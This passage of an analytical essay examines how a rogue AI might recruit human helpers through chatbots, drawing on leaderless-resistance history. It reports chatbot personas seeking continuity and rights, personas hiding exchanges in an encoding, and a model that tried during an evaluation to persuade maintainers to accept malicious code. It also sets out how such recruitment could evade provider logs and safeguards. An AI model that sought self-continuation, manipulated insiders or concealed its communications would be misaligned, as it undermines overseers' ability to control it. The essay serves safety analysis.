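| | Broadcaster | Virtual planner | Chatbot seeking help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Possibly millions | A few people at a time | Possibly millions, each in a separate conversation |
| Can answer a follower's doubts | No | Yes | Yes, at any hour |
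| Can supply money, parts or introductions | No | Sometimes | Only if it has access to accounts or other people |
| Who holds the messages | Everyone | The two people, and any informant | Usually the provider, for all users |
| How it ends | The appeal stays in circulation | The planner dies or loses contact | The provider changes the model, but private copies remain |

A ChatGPT user knows which company's product he is using, whereas Islamic State's recruits could not be sure whom they were writing to. But he can be badly wrong about what the product is. All 19 people in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied treated the chatbot as a person. Trust in a chatbot can collapse quickly. Small stopped believing when nobody came to the bookshop, and Lopez found that people most often recovered after "a lie too blatant". Others asked a second chatbot. One user who had believed for six months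 that his AI might be conscious changed his mind after a newer model challenged its claims. A more capable system could avoid making promises that users can quickly check.

An AI system that recruited through a commercial chatbot should be easier to detect, at least in principle, because the provider's servers would hold its conversations with every helper. Those servers would amount to the kind of headquarters that Louis Beam wanted to abolish. Encoding the messages wouldn't necessarily hide them. Lopez found two personas exchanging posts in a common computer encoding, which their users probably couldn't read, and she decoded them. But a model that someone runs on their own computer leaves no record with a provider.

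Investigators who obtained the logs would know who had suggested what, which they often can't establish after an attack inspired by a movement. They would still find it difficult to tell whether the model had a real aim, because the same message could come from flattery or role-play, and they could rarely tell which from a single conversation. They would have better evidence if a model repeatedly asked many unrelated users, unprompted, for things that served one result, and kept asking after they refused. People could also falsely claim to be acting for an AI, just as Islamic State has claimed attackers it had never heard of.

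A chatbot could have more control over a volunteer than a broadcaster does, because it could correct the volunteer's plan. It would have more trouble running a campaign, since commercial chatbots don't normally carry information from one user's conversation to another's, and Lopez found that different personas made up different doctrines. But leaderless resistance might suit AI systems better than it suited white supremacists in one respect, because copies of a single model, unlike Beam's readers, tend to respond alike to similar situations. The people they talk to would still differ, so even if the copies made consistent requests, the results might vary widely.

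An update would also change all copies of a model together. Lopez suspects that an update to ChatGPT on 27 March 2025 set off the surge in awakened personas at the start of April. If so, one update could raise the chance of trouble among all of a company's users in the same week, so cases would come in clusters.

### Would the useful help be violent?

An AI system that wanted to keep running or gain influence mostly couldn't do so by inspiring volunteers to carry out attacks. It would need computing power, money, people to host copies of it, and decisions in its favour. Bengio and colleagues mention more data centres and less regulation as goals a rogue AI might pursue, and politicians can supply both. A shooting in its name would give governments a reason to shut it down, and it would depend on buildings and power lines that it couldn't defend. The Oklahoma City bombing damaged a movement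 whose leaders hadn't ordered it, and an AI system's admirers could damage their own cause in the same way.

The people most useful to an AI system may work inside AI companies. Levy and colleagues concentrate on people whose decisions affect the development, containment and oversight of AI, such as safety researchers at the leading laboratories. They say that persuasion attacks are no longer theoretical, because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried during an evaluation to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Those people would not have needed to share the model's aims, or even know about them, to approve the change.

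A system in that position would gain little from a mass following. One engineer with the right permissions could help it more than 10,000 people posting about spirals, and he might think he was just doing his job. In that case he would be a dupe rather than a volunteer, so the history of inspired attacks is less relevant to him.

The personas Lopez studied mostly asked for peaceful things, such as memory, continuity and legal rights. The encoded exchange she deciphered included a rule against lethal force. That is mildly reassuring, but chatbots can write a rule without following it, and their admirers may not follow it either. A system whose goal was disruption for its own sake would have no reason to prefer peaceful help.

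### How well the safeguards work

Companies train chatbots to discourage violence and to refer people in distress to human help. This can fail badly in long conversations, as seen in the 19 sets of logs. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-5, released in August 2025, detects distress more accurately and can calm a conversation down. Referrals to a crisis line did not save Gavalas. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants went through repeated crises, and they suggest that trained responders could review flagged conversations and join them directly.

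Providers also scan conversations for signs of danger. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities". It banned her and considered telling the police. She got around the ban with a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia. Gavalas's father alleges that Google's system flagged his son's account 38 times without any person reviewing it, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google*. Google disputes the claims.

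More reporting would have drawbacks. If one in 10,000 of 300 million users wrote something alarming each week, reviewers would have to assess 30,000 people, nearly all of them harmless. Users may also object to the scrutiny. Two are suing OpenAI, alleging that outside companies have reviewed millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

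Courts may decide how far companies have to go. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, while the widow argues that constitutional free speech protections don't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in 2026. In November, the plaintiff in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) relied on it in a suit over a 13-year-old's self-harm, so it is too early to know what difference the law makes.

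All these measures were designed for users in trouble, and countering a system that was deliberately recruiting would require different ones. Lopez recommends that companies remove Spiral texts from the data they use to train new models, so that these models don't continue what earlier ones began. She doesn't expect this to end the problem, because people can keep running the personas on models they have already downloaded.
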